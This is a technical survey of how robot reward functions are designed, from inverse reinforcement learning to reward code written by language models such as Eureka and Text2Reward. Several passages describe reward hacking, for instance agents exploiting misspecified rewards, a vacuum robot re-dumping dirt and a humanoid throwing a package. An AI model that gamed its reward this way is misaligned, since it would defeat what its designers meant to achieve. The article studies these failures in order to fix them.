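# Rewards written by language models and the displacement of inverse reinforcement learning in robot learning

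## Reward functions and the attempt to infer them from demonstrations

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, a rule called the reward function scores the result, and a learning algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour to raise the score. In robotics, people have usually written this function by hand, which is slow and easy to get wrong. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an idea from the late 1990s, a person instead demonstrates the task, and an algorithm infers which reward function the person seems to be maximising. Since 2023, many researchers have had language models write the reward function, score the robot's behaviour or choose the better of two attempts.

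A language model takes text and produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each based on everything before it. A vision-language model (VLM) also accepts images or video, and answers in text or with a score. To provide rewards, a language model can turn a description of a task into a program that scores the robot, but someone or something else has to report what the robot did, whereas a VLM can work from camera footage.

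### What a reward function has to do

At each moment the learning agent, a robot or a game-playing program, is in some state, such as the angles of its joints and the positions of nearby objects. It takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the reward function returns a number. The agent's policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

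$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, usually slightly below 1. A reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37% of its value at $\gamma = 0.99$, while a reward only ten steps away keeps about a thousandth at $\gamma = 0.5$.

For many tasks, the reward that matches the goal most directly is 1 for success and 0 for everything else, but it is very hard to learn from. A robot arm learning to put a peg in a hole starts with more or less random movements and scores zero on attempt after attempt, which gives the algorithm no basis for favouring one movement over another. Designers therefore shape the reward by adding points for moving the hand towards the peg, gripping it and lifting it. Theorists have known since 1999 how to add such points without changing which policy is best, but designers who shape by intuition seldom follow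 that method, and their extra points can make some other behaviour earn more reward than doing the task. This leads to reward hacking, in which the agent earns high reward through behaviour that does not achieve what the reward was meant to measure. In the textbook example, a vacuum robot earns points each time it cleans up dirt, so its best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reports that more capable agents often earned more of the written reward and less of the intended one, sometimes with a sudden drop in the intended reward once capability passed a threshold.

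Practitioners design reward functions mostly by trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error on their most recent reward function. An earlier review of published work on self-driving cars, Knox, Allievi and colleagues' *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), had already found the practice to be pervasive in that field. A second figure is often cited alongside the 92%. *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), a paper on rewards written by a language model, cites the same survey for the claim that 89% of respondents called their rewards sub-optimal. The survey's own results give a slightly lower figure. Booth, Knox and colleagues asked whether respondents had seen suboptimal behaviour after training, and four of the 24 answered no, which leaves at most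 83%. Some of the others responded by changing the learning algorithm and not the reward.

In a controlled study in the same paper, Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience an hour to train an agent in a toy world called Hungry Thirsty. The agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and its goal is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and on every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The correct answer is close to trivial (1 when not hungry, 0 when hungry), and the available algorithms could learn from it. Yet 97% of the participants shaped the reward, and 53% submitted a reward function whose best policy was wrong in at least some layouts of the grid.

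The usual mistake was to rank the four states by how good they seemed. One participant reasoned that it was best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, worse to be only hungry, worse still to be only thirsty, and worst to be both, then set the rewards to match. This sounds fine as a list of preferences, but when the rewards are added up over 200 steps, the best available plan is to stand at the water and keep drinking.

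How well a reward function works also depends on the learning algorithm and its settings. The researchers trained agents on 5,196 different reward functions for this little world and ranked the functions by how well the agents did the real task. When they changed the discount factor or the learning rate, the new rankings barely correlated with the old ones. In a separate comparison of algorithms, agents trained on one reward function scored 232,055 with one standard algorithm and 107 with another. A practical reward function therefore has to specify the outcomes people want and help a particular algorithm find them, and it can do either of these well and the other badly.

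### Inferring the reward from behaviour

IRL addresses the first job. The formulation that most later work starts from is due to Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Their starting point is a known environment, meaning that the algorithm has the probabilities with which each action leads to each next state, and an expert whose policy $\pi$ is optimal for some unknown reward $R$. If the expert really is optimal, then in every state $s$ the expert's action must be at least as good as any alternative $a$:

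$$Q_R(s, \pi(s)) \ge Q_R(s, a)$$

$Q_R(s,a)$ is the expected return, under reward $R$, from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the expert from then on. Comparing the expert's action with each alternative rules out any reward that gives the alternative a higher $Q_R$, and the remaining rewards all explain the behaviour.

The set of rewards under which the expert's policy is optimal always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, because that reward makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell therefore preferred rewards under which the expert's action is much better than the next best one, and among those they favoured simple ones. This is a sensible convention, but it does not come from the demonstrations. Two of their three algorithms also need the expert's entire policy, which nobody has for a human being. The third needs only recorded trajectories.

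Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used rewards inferred from demonstrations to train policies. They took this approach because they could drive but did not believe they could write down a reward function for driving well. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, where the features $\phi$ might record which lane the car is in or whether it has just hit something. A person chooses the features, and the algorithm searches for the weights $w$.

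Under that assumption, a policy's expected return is $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, so it depends on the policy only through the feature expectations $\mu(\pi)$, the average discounted total of each feature that the policy accumulates. The algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the expert's expected return exceeds that of every policy found so far by the largest margin, and stops if that margin is tiny. Otherwise it trains a new policy by reinforcement learning on those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats. At the end, some mixture of the policies has nearly the same feature expectations as the expert, so it earns nearly the same return under the expert's true weights, whatever those are.

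Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers the learned policy's performance but not the reward, which they acknowledge their method may never recover. In their driving experiment, one of them drove on a simulated highway for two minutes in each of five styles, from polite to actively malicious, and the learned policies reproduced every style. The reward weights mostly made sense, with collisions weighted negatively for the polite style and positively for the malicious one. But collisions also received a small positive weight for the style that kept to the middle lane and ignored all other cars.

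Each driving style needed only two minutes of demonstration, but learning it took 30 rounds, each of which required solving a complete reinforcement learning problem. That hardly matters in a simplified simulator with five actions, but it is a serious burden for a robot whose single training run takes hours. Behaviour cloning avoids this inner loop by skipping the reward and training a policy to copy the recorded actions directly. IRL requires more computation but can learn from fewer demonstrations. In a grid-world test, Abbeel and Ng's method approached the expert's performance with far fewer expert trajectories than the simple copying methods needed.

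Matching features leaves an ambiguity of its own, because many different mixtures of policies can match the same totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolved it by choosing the distribution over behaviour that commits itself to nothing beyond the match. When actions have predictable results, that distribution has a simple form. The probability of a trajectory $\zeta$ is proportional to the exponential of its total reward:

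$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}$$

$f_\zeta$ counts the features along the trajectory, $\theta$ holds the reward weights, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Two trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and a trajectory with one more unit of reward is about 2.7 times as likely. The expert can now make mistakes, since worse trajectories are less likely but still possible. The zero reward is also no longer a good explanation of consistent behavior, because it would make all trajectories equally likely.

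The algorithm learns the weights by repeatedly computing how often a driver with the current weights would use each kind of road, comparing that with what real drivers did, and adjusting the weights to reduce the difference. Ziebart and colleagues tested this in Pittsburgh, using a map of more than 300,000 road segments and over 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers. On held-out trips, the predicted route shared 79% of its distance with the one the driver took, which beat the other IRL methods they tried. A baseline that always predicted the fastest route reached 72%, so the gain over a simple handwritten reward was real but modest.

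Ziebart's work on driving routes relied on a complete road map, a destination for every trip and 22 hand-chosen features. The method sweeps through the problem's states and actions every time the weights change, although it does not need to train a policy by trial and error in each round. This sweep is feasible for a road network but not, without approximation, for the continuously varying joint angles of a robot hand.

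### One demonstration, two rewards

The Hungry Thirsty task illustrates the ambiguity. Its correct reward is 1 for each step the player is not hungry and 0 otherwise. A participant in the study by Booth and colleagues submitted a different reward, which gave −0.05 when the player was both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 when the player was only one of the two, and 1 when the player was neither. When food and water are in adjacent corners, the best policies under the two rewards do the real task equally well. Someone watching a competent player shuttle between water and food in that layout could not tell which reward the player had in mind.

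If the food is moved to the opposite corner, the agent should still make the trip under the correct reward, because standing at the water earns nothing. Under the participant's reward, standing at the water earns 0.5 a step. Once at the food, the agent eats for about ten steps before thirst returns, earning 0.5 more per step than it would at the water, so the visit gains roughly 5 points, ignoring discounting. It then walks back thirsty, losing 0.55 a step compared with staying at the water. When the corners are 3 steps apart, the loss is 1.65 and the trip is worthwhile. At 9 steps, the loss is 4.95, which cancels the gain, and about six trips in ten fail because the agent gets thirsty before reaching the food. The best policy is then to stay at the water and go hungry, as the researchers also found when they solved the game exactly.

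No amount of footage from the first layout would distinguish between the candidate rewards, but footage from the second would. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined, but that demonstrations from sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, can resolve the ambiguity for policies roughly like Ziebart's. But in practice a robot maker would need to know which new environments would distinguish the candidates, and the reward function was meant to handle situations that nobody had demonstrated.

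The second difficulty is that people do not act optimally, which seems to me a worse problem than the first is usually made out to be.

A recording of a driver taking the long way home doesn't show whether the driver likes the view or doesn't know the short cut. Any IRL algorithm therefore needs a model of how behaviour relates to preferences. Ng and Russell assumed that the demonstrator acts optimally, while Ziebart assumed that the demonstrator's mistakes follow a particular mathematical form. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) stress that the true relationship in humans is very complex and practically impossible to model exactly.

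### Why behaviour looked like the right source

Despite these problems, there were good reasons to hope that machines could learn human values from demonstrations. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the 2000 paper, made the case most plainly in slides for a January 2017 conference. He proposed that a robot's only objective should be to realise human values, that it should start out uncertain about what those values are, and that "the best source of information about human values is human behavior" (Russell, 2017).

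Uncertainty about the objective was central to the proposal. In an interview, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell objected that an ordinary reinforcement learning system optimises whatever reward signal it receives and has no way to check whether the objective is wrong. A system that infers the objective can hold several hypotheses about it and revise them. Russell described the Bayesian version of IRL, in which the machine starts with prior beliefs about what a person is trying to do and updates them with each action it observes.

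Russell also thought the inference natural because people routinely infer one another's preferences and use them as a basis for helping, a point made in the summary of one of his research grants, reproduced in *AI Researcher Stuart Russell* (Kumar, 2016). In an essay for Edge, Russell describes a domestic robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning and learns something about when coffee is desirable. The robot learns what its owner wants so that it can help, without coming to want coffee itself.

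Others had a more practical reason for inferring rewards. Arora and Doshi's (2018) survey describes IRL as modelling another agent's preferences from its behaviour to avoid specifying a reward by hand. If the reward is the most compact and transferable description of a task, as Abbeel and Ng took their whole field to presuppose, then a robot that has learned the reward can adapt to a new kitchen or traffic pattern, while one that has copied movements may fail.

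*Defining and characterizing reward gaming*, a theoretical paper from 2022, concludes that a stand-in for the true reward must meet very demanding standards before it is safe to optimise. It suggests using rewards learned by IRL to help train a policy, rather than treating them as specifications of what people want.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) had not become the normal way to obtain a reward. In the survey by Booth and colleagues, where respondents could give several answers, 15 of the 24 had written the first version of their reward function by intuition and 15 had borrowed someone else's. Six had used IRL or some other method based on demonstrations. The sample is small, but it suggests that when language models arrived, the main practice they had to displace was adjusting rewards by hand. In a 2004 footnote, Abbeel and Ng remarked that the reward function is often easy to state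 in English, and that for driving it might be "personal happiness". The hard part was turning the English into a function of the states that a learning algorithm could use.

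## Turning an instruction into a reward function

By 2023, language models could write code well enough to attempt that translation. In the simplest version, a person gives the model a one-sentence instruction for the robot and a description of the robot and its surroundings. The model writes a reward function as a program, and an optimiser searches for behaviour that scores well under it. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, groups three such systems together: Language to Rewards, Text2Reward and EUREKA, which adds a loop of training and revision. In all three, the language model writes the reward function and the optimiser works out the joint movements.

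This division suits the text language models are trained on. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues argued in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (2023) that people usually describe outcomes, such as a robot standing up, and seldom say how much torque to apply to a hip motor. An outcome is much closer to a reward than to a motor command.

### Choosing from a menu of reward terms

Yu and colleagues wrote the ingredients of the reward themselves, and every reward in their system has the same form:

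$$R(s,a) = -\sum_i w_i \, n_i\big(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big)$$

Each $r_i$ measures how far the robot is from one target $\psi_i$, the function $n_i$ turns that gap into a penalty, in practice by squaring it, and $w_i$ is the penalty's weight. If the torso should be 0.65 m above the ground and is at 0.30 m, the gap is 0.35 m.

The reward used by Yu and colleagues resembles Abbeel and Ng's weighted sum of features, but Abbeel and Ng learned the weights from demonstrations. Yu and colleagues set default weights that made the terms roughly equal in size, and the language model selected which terms to switch on and set their targets.

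Their system prompts OpenAI's GPT-4 twice. In the first prompt, GPT-4 is told to describe the motion using a fixed template, with blanks for values such as the torso's pitch and height and the height of each foot. This prompt also includes facts about the robot, such as that its torso is about 0.3 m high when it stands on four feet and about 0.65 m high on two. For "stand upright on two back feet like a human", GPT-4 described a torso pitched up 90 degrees at 0.65 m, with the front feet at 0.65 m and the back feet on the ground. In the second prompt, GPT-4 is told to turn the description into calls to a few functions that set the targets. When the researchers skipped the first prompt, one of the resulting programs set the torso's height to 0.6 m and its pitch to zero, which is a raised but horizontal body.

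The controller then uses model predictive control, which requires no training. It searches in a physics simulator for a short sequence of actions that scores well, applies the current action, checks where the robot is and plans again. The user sees the result immediately and can correct it. Teaching the simulated four-legged robot to moonwalk took four instructions. On the first attempt its feet swung the wrong way, and the model flipped the sign of the swing after the user explained what a moonwalk is.

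The researchers tested the system on 17 tasks, some for the four-legged robot and some for a simulated arm with a many-jointed hand. They generated ten reward programs per task and ran each one 50 times. The system solved about 90% of the tasks, compared with 50% for a baseline in which the language model wrote programs out of ready-made movements. The overall comparison credits each system with the best program it generated for a task, so someone who generates only one should expect a lower success rate. The baseline also had a limited set of movements. For the hand, it could only move the palm to a position, open the fingers and close them, whereas the reward programs could use a term for how far open the drawer was. Some of the 40-point gap probably reflects which movements and reward terms the researchers chose to provide.

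### A drawer reward worked by hand

For "open the drawer", the model made two calls, one asking for the palm to be at the handle and one for the drawer to be fully open. With the default weights and squared penalties, they amount to this:

```python
def reward(palm, handle, opening):    # opening: 0 = shut, 1 = fully open
    distance = norm(palm - handle)    # in metres
    return -5 * distance**2 - 10 * (1 - opening)**2
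```

Suppose that the hand starts 0.4 m from the handle and the drawer is shut:

$$-5(0.4)^2 - 10(1-0)^2 = -0.8 - 10 = -10.8$$

Later the hand is on the handle and the drawer is half open:

$$-5(0)^2 - 10(1-0.5)^2 = 0 - 2.5 = -2.5$$

When the hand reaches the handle and the drawer is still shut, the reward rises by 0.8 to −10. This increase is the only incentive to move the hand to the handle. The single-prompt version of the system often left out the distance term. Without it, the reward stays at −10 wherever the hand goes, until the drawer happens to move.

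### Letting the model write the whole program

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) removed the menu. Its prompt describes the environment in a short set of Python classes, which specify two cubes, each with a position and a velocity, and a robot with a gripper position and a function that checks whether it is holding something. The model can write any program that uses these. The prompt also lists what a reward for handling objects usually contains (the distance from gripper to object, the gap between the object's state and its goal, a penalty for large actions) and recommends giving reward in stages. Experts therefore still supply knowledge of reward design, but mostly once per environment instead of once per task. In a second mode, the prompt also includes the reward code for the most similar task in a library, excluding the task itself.

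The system runs each program and returns any error messages to the model for repair. The researchers read 200 unrepaired programs and found errors in about one in ten, most often the use of an attribute that belonged to a different class. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote these programs, and current models presumably make fewer such errors. The check shows only that a program runs, so a program can pass it and still reward the wrong behavior.

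Training policies on the rewards is a better test. On 13 of 17 simulated manipulation tasks, policies trained on the generated code did about as well as those trained on the benchmarks' expert-written rewards, or better. Xie and colleagues had tuned the learning settings for the expert rewards and then kept them fixed. If anything, this put the generated code at a disadvantage, since the ranking of rewards in Hungry Thirsty depended strongly on such settings. They also trained policies for six new movements, including flips for a one-legged hopper and a leg wave for a four-legged "ant", with success rates from 94% to 100%. They had no expert rewards to compare with for these movements, and they judged success themselves from videos.

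Much of the benefit of free-form code seems to come from the `if` statement. Xie and colleagues deleted every condition from the expert rewards for six tasks, leaving a plain sum of terms like the one in Language to Rewards. Policies still learned the three simpler tasks, such as lifting a cube, but failed on the three harder ones. A conditional reward can withhold the term for lifting until the gripper holds the cube, whereas every term in a plain sum is always active.

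Text2Reward also lets a person watch the trained policy and give feedback on it. The first reward for "control the Ant to lie down" penalised torso height, speed and effort, but had no term for which way up the robot should be. A user who saw the result asked for the other orientation, and the model rewrote the reward to match.

A second case took more repair. The task was to place one cube on another and let go, but the robot stacked the cube and kept hold of it. The reward code gave up to 3 points a step for holding the cube in place. Letting go gave 5 if the cube then lay still in the right spot and at most 1 otherwise, so a robot that still placed the cube badly could score higher by holding on. After a comment that the robot should release the cube, the new code gave 5 points for a cube resting in place and another 5 once the gripper was off it. Within two rounds of comments, the success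 rate rose from zero to nearly 100% when the language model had started from an example program, and by less when it had not. The comments were meant to come from an ordinary user who saw only the video and the learning curve, but the authors wrote them themselves.

### What code offers and what it needs

Anyone who can read Python can find the code that left the cube unreleased and fix it in a line or two. A neural network trained to output rewards doesn't show why it gave a particular reward, and correcting it usually means collecting more data. Xie and colleagues draw this contrast between reward code and IRL. It holds for later versions of IRL that learn a neural reward, but less so for Abbeel and Ng's, whose weights on named features can also be inspected.

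Reading the code can also reveal a fault before training. One of the Text2Reward programs for opening a cabinet drawer, written without an example, adds a full point at every step in which the drawer is motionless, including when it is shut. But readable code can still contain faults that people miss, as the four-number rewards in Hungry Thirsty showed.

A reward written as code needs a name and a measurement for every quantity it uses. The drawer function needs the position of the palm, the position of the handle and the fraction by which the drawer is open. A simulator has all three because it computes them in order to run. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, states more generally that rewards written as code require a symbolic representation of the environment. Even in simulation, a long list of variables causes problems. *Text2Touch*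 (2025), which trains a robot hand to manipulate objects by touch, has over 70 variables, compared with about ten in EUREKA's examples. Spelling out every variable's name and type in the prompt greatly reduced the number of programs that failed.

On a real robot, the quantities a reward depends on, such as how far open a drawer is, have to be estimated from sensors. For their trials on a real arm, Yu and colleagues used an object detector to find things in the camera image, fitted a box around the matching depth points and located the table with a printed marker. The arm picked up an apple in seven of ten trials, picked up a cube in seven of ten and opened a drawer in eight of ten. Their controller uses the reward to plan while the robot moves, so it needs these estimates throughout. Text2Reward needs the reward only during training, in simulation, but its policies took the positions of the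 cubes as input, so the real robot still needed a camera system to estimate them.

The main complaint from people who train on physical robots is that rewards are hard to measure. In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) object that even a perfectly defined reward takes a lot of engineering to measure. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) adds that methods using rewards written by language models often need extensive practice in simulation, far more than is practical on a real robot. Its method keeps the reward as a readable formula, but computes it from motion tracked in video and fits it to a small set of demonstrations.

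Even with full access to the simulator, some outcomes are hard to check with a written rule. In *RoboStep*, Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2026) give the examples of deciding from particle positions whether a cloth is folded or a liquid has been poured. They compared written rules with a VLM for judging when each step of a task was complete. Across 75 simulated tasks, the rules led to a higher success rate (58.8% against 49.0%), but the VLM did slightly better on cloth and other deformable objects (31.5% against 27.0%) and better on liquids (51.9% against 39.5%).

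### Splitting the task into stages

The drawer reward depends on the weights 5 and 10, and a model that writes such a sum from scratch has to guess them. One way to avoid this is to have the model write only a measure of how far the task has advanced, as in *Automated Rewards via LLM-Generated Progress Functions* (2024). The learning algorithm then earns a bonus for reaching levels of progress it has seldom visited. This method needed a twentieth as many training runs as EUREKA and did slightly better on a benchmark of two-handed manipulation.

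Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, combine a progress measure with explicit stages. In a single answer, the model writes a list of subtasks such as "move to object" and "grasp object", a function that works out from the current state which subtask the robot is on, and a progress function $\Phi(s)$. Within each subtask, progress runs from 0 to 1, and each completed subtask adds 1. The reward is the change in progress, plus a bonus $b$ for success:

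$$r_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) + b \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{success}]$$

For the drawer, the stages could be reaching the handle and pulling. Progress would be $1 - d/0.4$ while the hand is at a distance $d$ from the handle, and 1 plus the opening once the hand is there. There are no weights to balance. The first of the two states above then has a progress of 0 and the second 1.5. Moving from the first to the second earns about 1.5 in total, and losing the handle and starting again loses all of it.

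This is the 1999 recipe for adding points without changing which policy is best. It works because the progress terms cancel when added up over an episode:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The starting progress is the same whatever the robot does, and the discounted final progress shrinks towards zero as the episode gets longer. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 500 steps, it is under 1% of its undiscounted value. That leaves the success bonus, which depends on the benchmark's test for success. The method thus divides the two jobs of a practical reward function between the success test, which specifies the outcome, and the model's code, which only helps the algorithm find it.

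Zhang, Gao and colleagues also tried using progress itself as the reward at every step. The success rate rose and then fell while the reward kept rising, as one would expect if the policy had learned to stay in nearly finished states. Leaving a drawer half open would give a reward of 1.5 at every step under that scheme, but gives a slightly negative one when the reward is the change in progress.

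The full method succeeded close to 100% of the time on two long tasks, getting an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright. The comparison methods, including Text2Reward, stayed below 15%. The researchers used GPT-4o throughout, including for the Text2Reward programs on these two tasks, so a stronger language model does not explain the gain.

The generated code still contains mistakes. In the researchers' published sample program for carrying an object to a goal, progress climbs towards 3 as the object approaches, but the final stage returns 1 instead of 4, so the robot loses about 2 points on arrival. In theory this cannot change which policy is best over a long enough episode, but the learner has to get past a penalty that only the success bonus can outweigh.

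*RoboStep* tests the effect of stages more directly, because it uses the same step rewards with and without them. GPT-5.5 wrote a separate reward for each step of a task, and Zhang, Yi and colleagues either switched from one to the next as the robot advanced or kept them all active at once. The average success rate was 67.8% with switching and 42.8% without. Only the switched version included a bonus at each transition, so switching may not explain the whole difference. In these runs, both policies received the current step number as an input. Without that input, the averages were much closer, at 46.9% and 40.2%, and the switched reward did worse on one of the three benchmarks, presumably because the policy could not detect which reward was active.

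## Improving reward code by training and revising

A language model that writes a reward in one attempt gets no feedback on how a learning algorithm responds to it, and the Hungry Thirsty results suggest that even people with reinforcement learning experience predict that response badly. Text2Reward dealt with this by letting a person watch the trained policy and comment on it. Eureka, a system by Ma and colleagues, automated that step. It trains a policy on every working reward the model writes, scores the policies and feeds the results back to the model, which writes new versions of the best reward.

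### Eureka's search

The search needs a measure of success that stays fixed while the rewards change. Ma and colleagues adapted the reward design problem, an older formulation by Singh, Lewis and Barto:

$$R^{*} \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} F\big(\mathcal{A}_M(R)\big)$$

$M$ is the environment and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions to choose from. The learning algorithm $\mathcal{A}_M$ takes a reward function and returns a policy, which the fitness function $F$ scores. $F$ may be a poor reward to train on, for instance because it is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, but the search only needs $F$ to score finished policies.

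The best reward $R$ is whichever one leads this particular algorithm to a policy with high fitness, and the formula doesn't require it to resemble $F$. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which re-implements 14 reward design methods in a common framework called BIRD, recounts that Singh and his co-authors tried every candidate. Their rewards were small tables with a value for each combination of features such as hunger and thirst. Eureka's candidates are Python programs, and there are too many possible programs to try them all, so a language model proposes them.

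In each run, GPT-4 (the March 2023 version) receives a task description and the simulator's source code. A script first removes any existing reward and trims the code to the parts that define the state and action variables. The model then writes 16 reward functions independently. Eureka trains a policy on each one that works and ranks the policies with the fitness function. The winning reward goes back into the prompt with a report on how its training went, and the model writes 16 modified versions. After five rounds, the run returns the best reward it has found. Ma and colleagues made five runs per task, so each task used 400 reward functions and up to 400 trained policies.

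One reason to write 16 rewards at a time is that some of the programs may crash. If half of all programs crashed, all 16 would crash in about one round in 65,000. In practice, every environment had at least one working program in its first batch.

The report on training is the other main part of the method. The language model is prompted for code that returns each component of the reward separately as well as the total. Eureka records the components and the fitness score at intervals during training, then prints them as lists of numbers. A fitness score of zero doesn't show which component is at fault, but a component that stays flat throughout training is a likely cause. When Ma and colleagues reduced the report to the fitness scores, the average normalised score on nine of their tasks fell by 28.6%, with larger drops on the robots with more joints to control.

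Ma and colleagues publish an example of the revisions, for a robot hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation. The first version added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward. This had the sign backwards, since the hand earned more by keeping its fingers away. The revised version gives a bonus for closeness, makes the orientation term sharper and adds a penalty on the object's rotation speed. In simplified form, the new parts are:

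```python
penalty = exp(-5 * (speed - 0.5)) if speed > 0.5 else 0
total = 0.5 * orientation + 0.3 * closeness - 0.2 * penalty
```

This term subtracts less from the reward as spinning gets faster, although its name in the code, angular velocity penalty, suggests the opposite. It subtracts about 0.12 at a speed of 0.6 and about 0.0001 at a speed of 2. A person reading the code could notice the mismatch, but the search has no step that checks for it. The search keeps whichever reward produces the fittest policy, so a mislabelled term survives if it happens to help or does no harm.

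### How Eureka compared with expert rewards

The test covered 29 simulated tasks and ten kinds of robot. Nine tasks came from the Isaac simulator and ranged from balancing a pole to walking and flying. The other 20 involved a pair of five-fingered robot hands in tasks such as passing an object from one hand to the other. The test compared the language model's rewards with those written by the benchmarks' designers.

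Ma and colleagues report that Eureka outperformed the expert rewards on 83% of the tasks, or 24 of 29. In their more detailed account, they write that Eureka matched or exceeded the expert rewards on all nine Isaac tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed ones. That also makes 24, so the 83% appears to include ties.

They also report an average normalised improvement of 52%. Since the Isaac tasks measure fitness in different units, the researchers put the scores on a common scale:

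$$\frac{\text{Eureka} - \text{Sparse}}{|\text{Human} - \text{Sparse}|}$$

"Sparse" is the fitness of a policy trained directly on the fitness function. If that policy scores 2, a policy trained on the expert reward scores 6, and one trained on Eureka's reward scores 8, the normalised score is 1.5, or 50% better than the expert. The ratio can become very large when the expert reward is barely better than the sparse one, so an average of these ratios is less representative of a typical task than it seems.

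The learning settings favoured the experts, because the benchmark designers had tuned them to make their own rewards work. Eureka had an advantage in selection, since it picked its reward from up to 400 candidates using the same fitness function that later graded it, and an expert working by hand presumably tried far fewer. The researchers did train five new policies on each final reward, which guards against choosing a reward because of one lucky training run. Language to Rewards, which they supplied with terms taken from the expert rewards, performed comparably to Eureka only on simple tasks such as pole balancing.

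Ma and colleagues also tried a task for which there was no expert-written reward, in which a simulated hand spins a pen through its fingers. They had Eureka write a reward for turning the pen to random orientations and trained a policy on it. They then continued training that policy, with the same reward, on the sequence of orientations that makes up a spin. The resulting policy spun the pen for many cycles in a row. Neither a policy trained from scratch on spinning nor the policy from the first stage alone could complete one cycle. Success therefore depended on the reward and on splitting the training into two stages, which people had decided to do.

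### Whether revising beats rewriting

Ma and colleagues compared two rounds of 16 rewards with a single round of 32 to check whether a search that trains hundreds of policies might do well just by making many attempts. The two rounds did better on both benchmarks, and the researchers concluded that revision was indispensable.

BIRD's developers tested Eureka on ten tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark for a simulated robot arm. They gave it 80 candidates per task and varied the number of rounds these were spread over. A single round of 80, with no feedback, did about as well as Eureka's original five rounds of 16, with a success rate 0.01 higher.

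With only 16 candidates, the way the search was arranged made little difference on seven of the tasks. On the other three (opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object), a single round did worst. Feedback seems to matter when the task is hard and the budget is small. Many of the Meta-World tasks are close to solved however the search is arranged, so feedback can't improve the results much.

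The textual report fared similarly. BIRD's developers switched 30 design choices on and off across nine tasks, and feedback on individual reward components was not among the four that clearly helped. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 28.6% fall in Eureka. Ma and colleagues saw the largest losses on robots with many joints, whereas BIRD's test used an arm and a few simple simulated bodies. BIRD's main experiments also used a different model, Claude Opus 5, to write the rewards, and a model that writes a good first draft has less to gain from a report on it.

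The four choices that did help were plain ones:

- showing the model the last four turns of the search
- summarising the feedback
- ranking rewards by task success
- judging each reward by the point in training where its policy earned the most of that reward, and not by the end of training

Revision also does not bring the reward closer to the one the benchmark's designers wrote. BIRD's developers measured the distance between the two in a way that ignores harmless shaping terms. Across 40 combinations of method and Meta-World task, the distance fell significantly between the first round and the last in one case and rose in ten. Closeness to the designers' reward did not predict how well a policy performed either. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee for IRL likewise covered only the behaviour, not the reward.

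### Diagnosing failures from video

A humanoid robot can deliver a package to a target by pushing it or throwing it. A fitness function that checks only where the package ends up gives both methods the same score, and a list of reward components may not show the difference either. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) found that Eureka's policy threw the package, although the instruction was to stand behind it, maintain contact and push.

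Their system, RDA, keeps Eureka's loop but ranks the rewards by how the policies look on video. GPT-5 first splits the instruction into subtasks, seven for the package, and writes rewards with components for them. After training, it receives 20 frames from each of three episodes, along with the values of the reward components. It scores each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1 and explains the score. RDA keeps the reward with the highest average score, rewords any subtask whose description was too loose, and asks for new code that addresses the failures.

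In one round, the robot leaned its torso against the box and shoved it forward. GPT-5 gave the subtask "place both hands on the rear face of the box" a mark of 0.5 and noted that the hand contact was weak. The old code rewarded the average contact of the two hands and, separately, the forward speed of the box. Leaning therefore lost a little on the contact term and earned everything on the speed term. The new code multiplies the speed term by the contact of whichever hand is touching less:

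$$r_{\text{forward}} = r_{\text{speed}} \cdot \min(c_{\text{left}}, c_{\text{right}})$$

If the left hand has a contact score of 0.8 and the right hand is in the air, the average is 0.4, which looks like partial success, but the minimum is 0, so moving the box forward now earns no reward. Text2Reward's harder tasks depended on the same kind of condition, but here the model added it after a failure.

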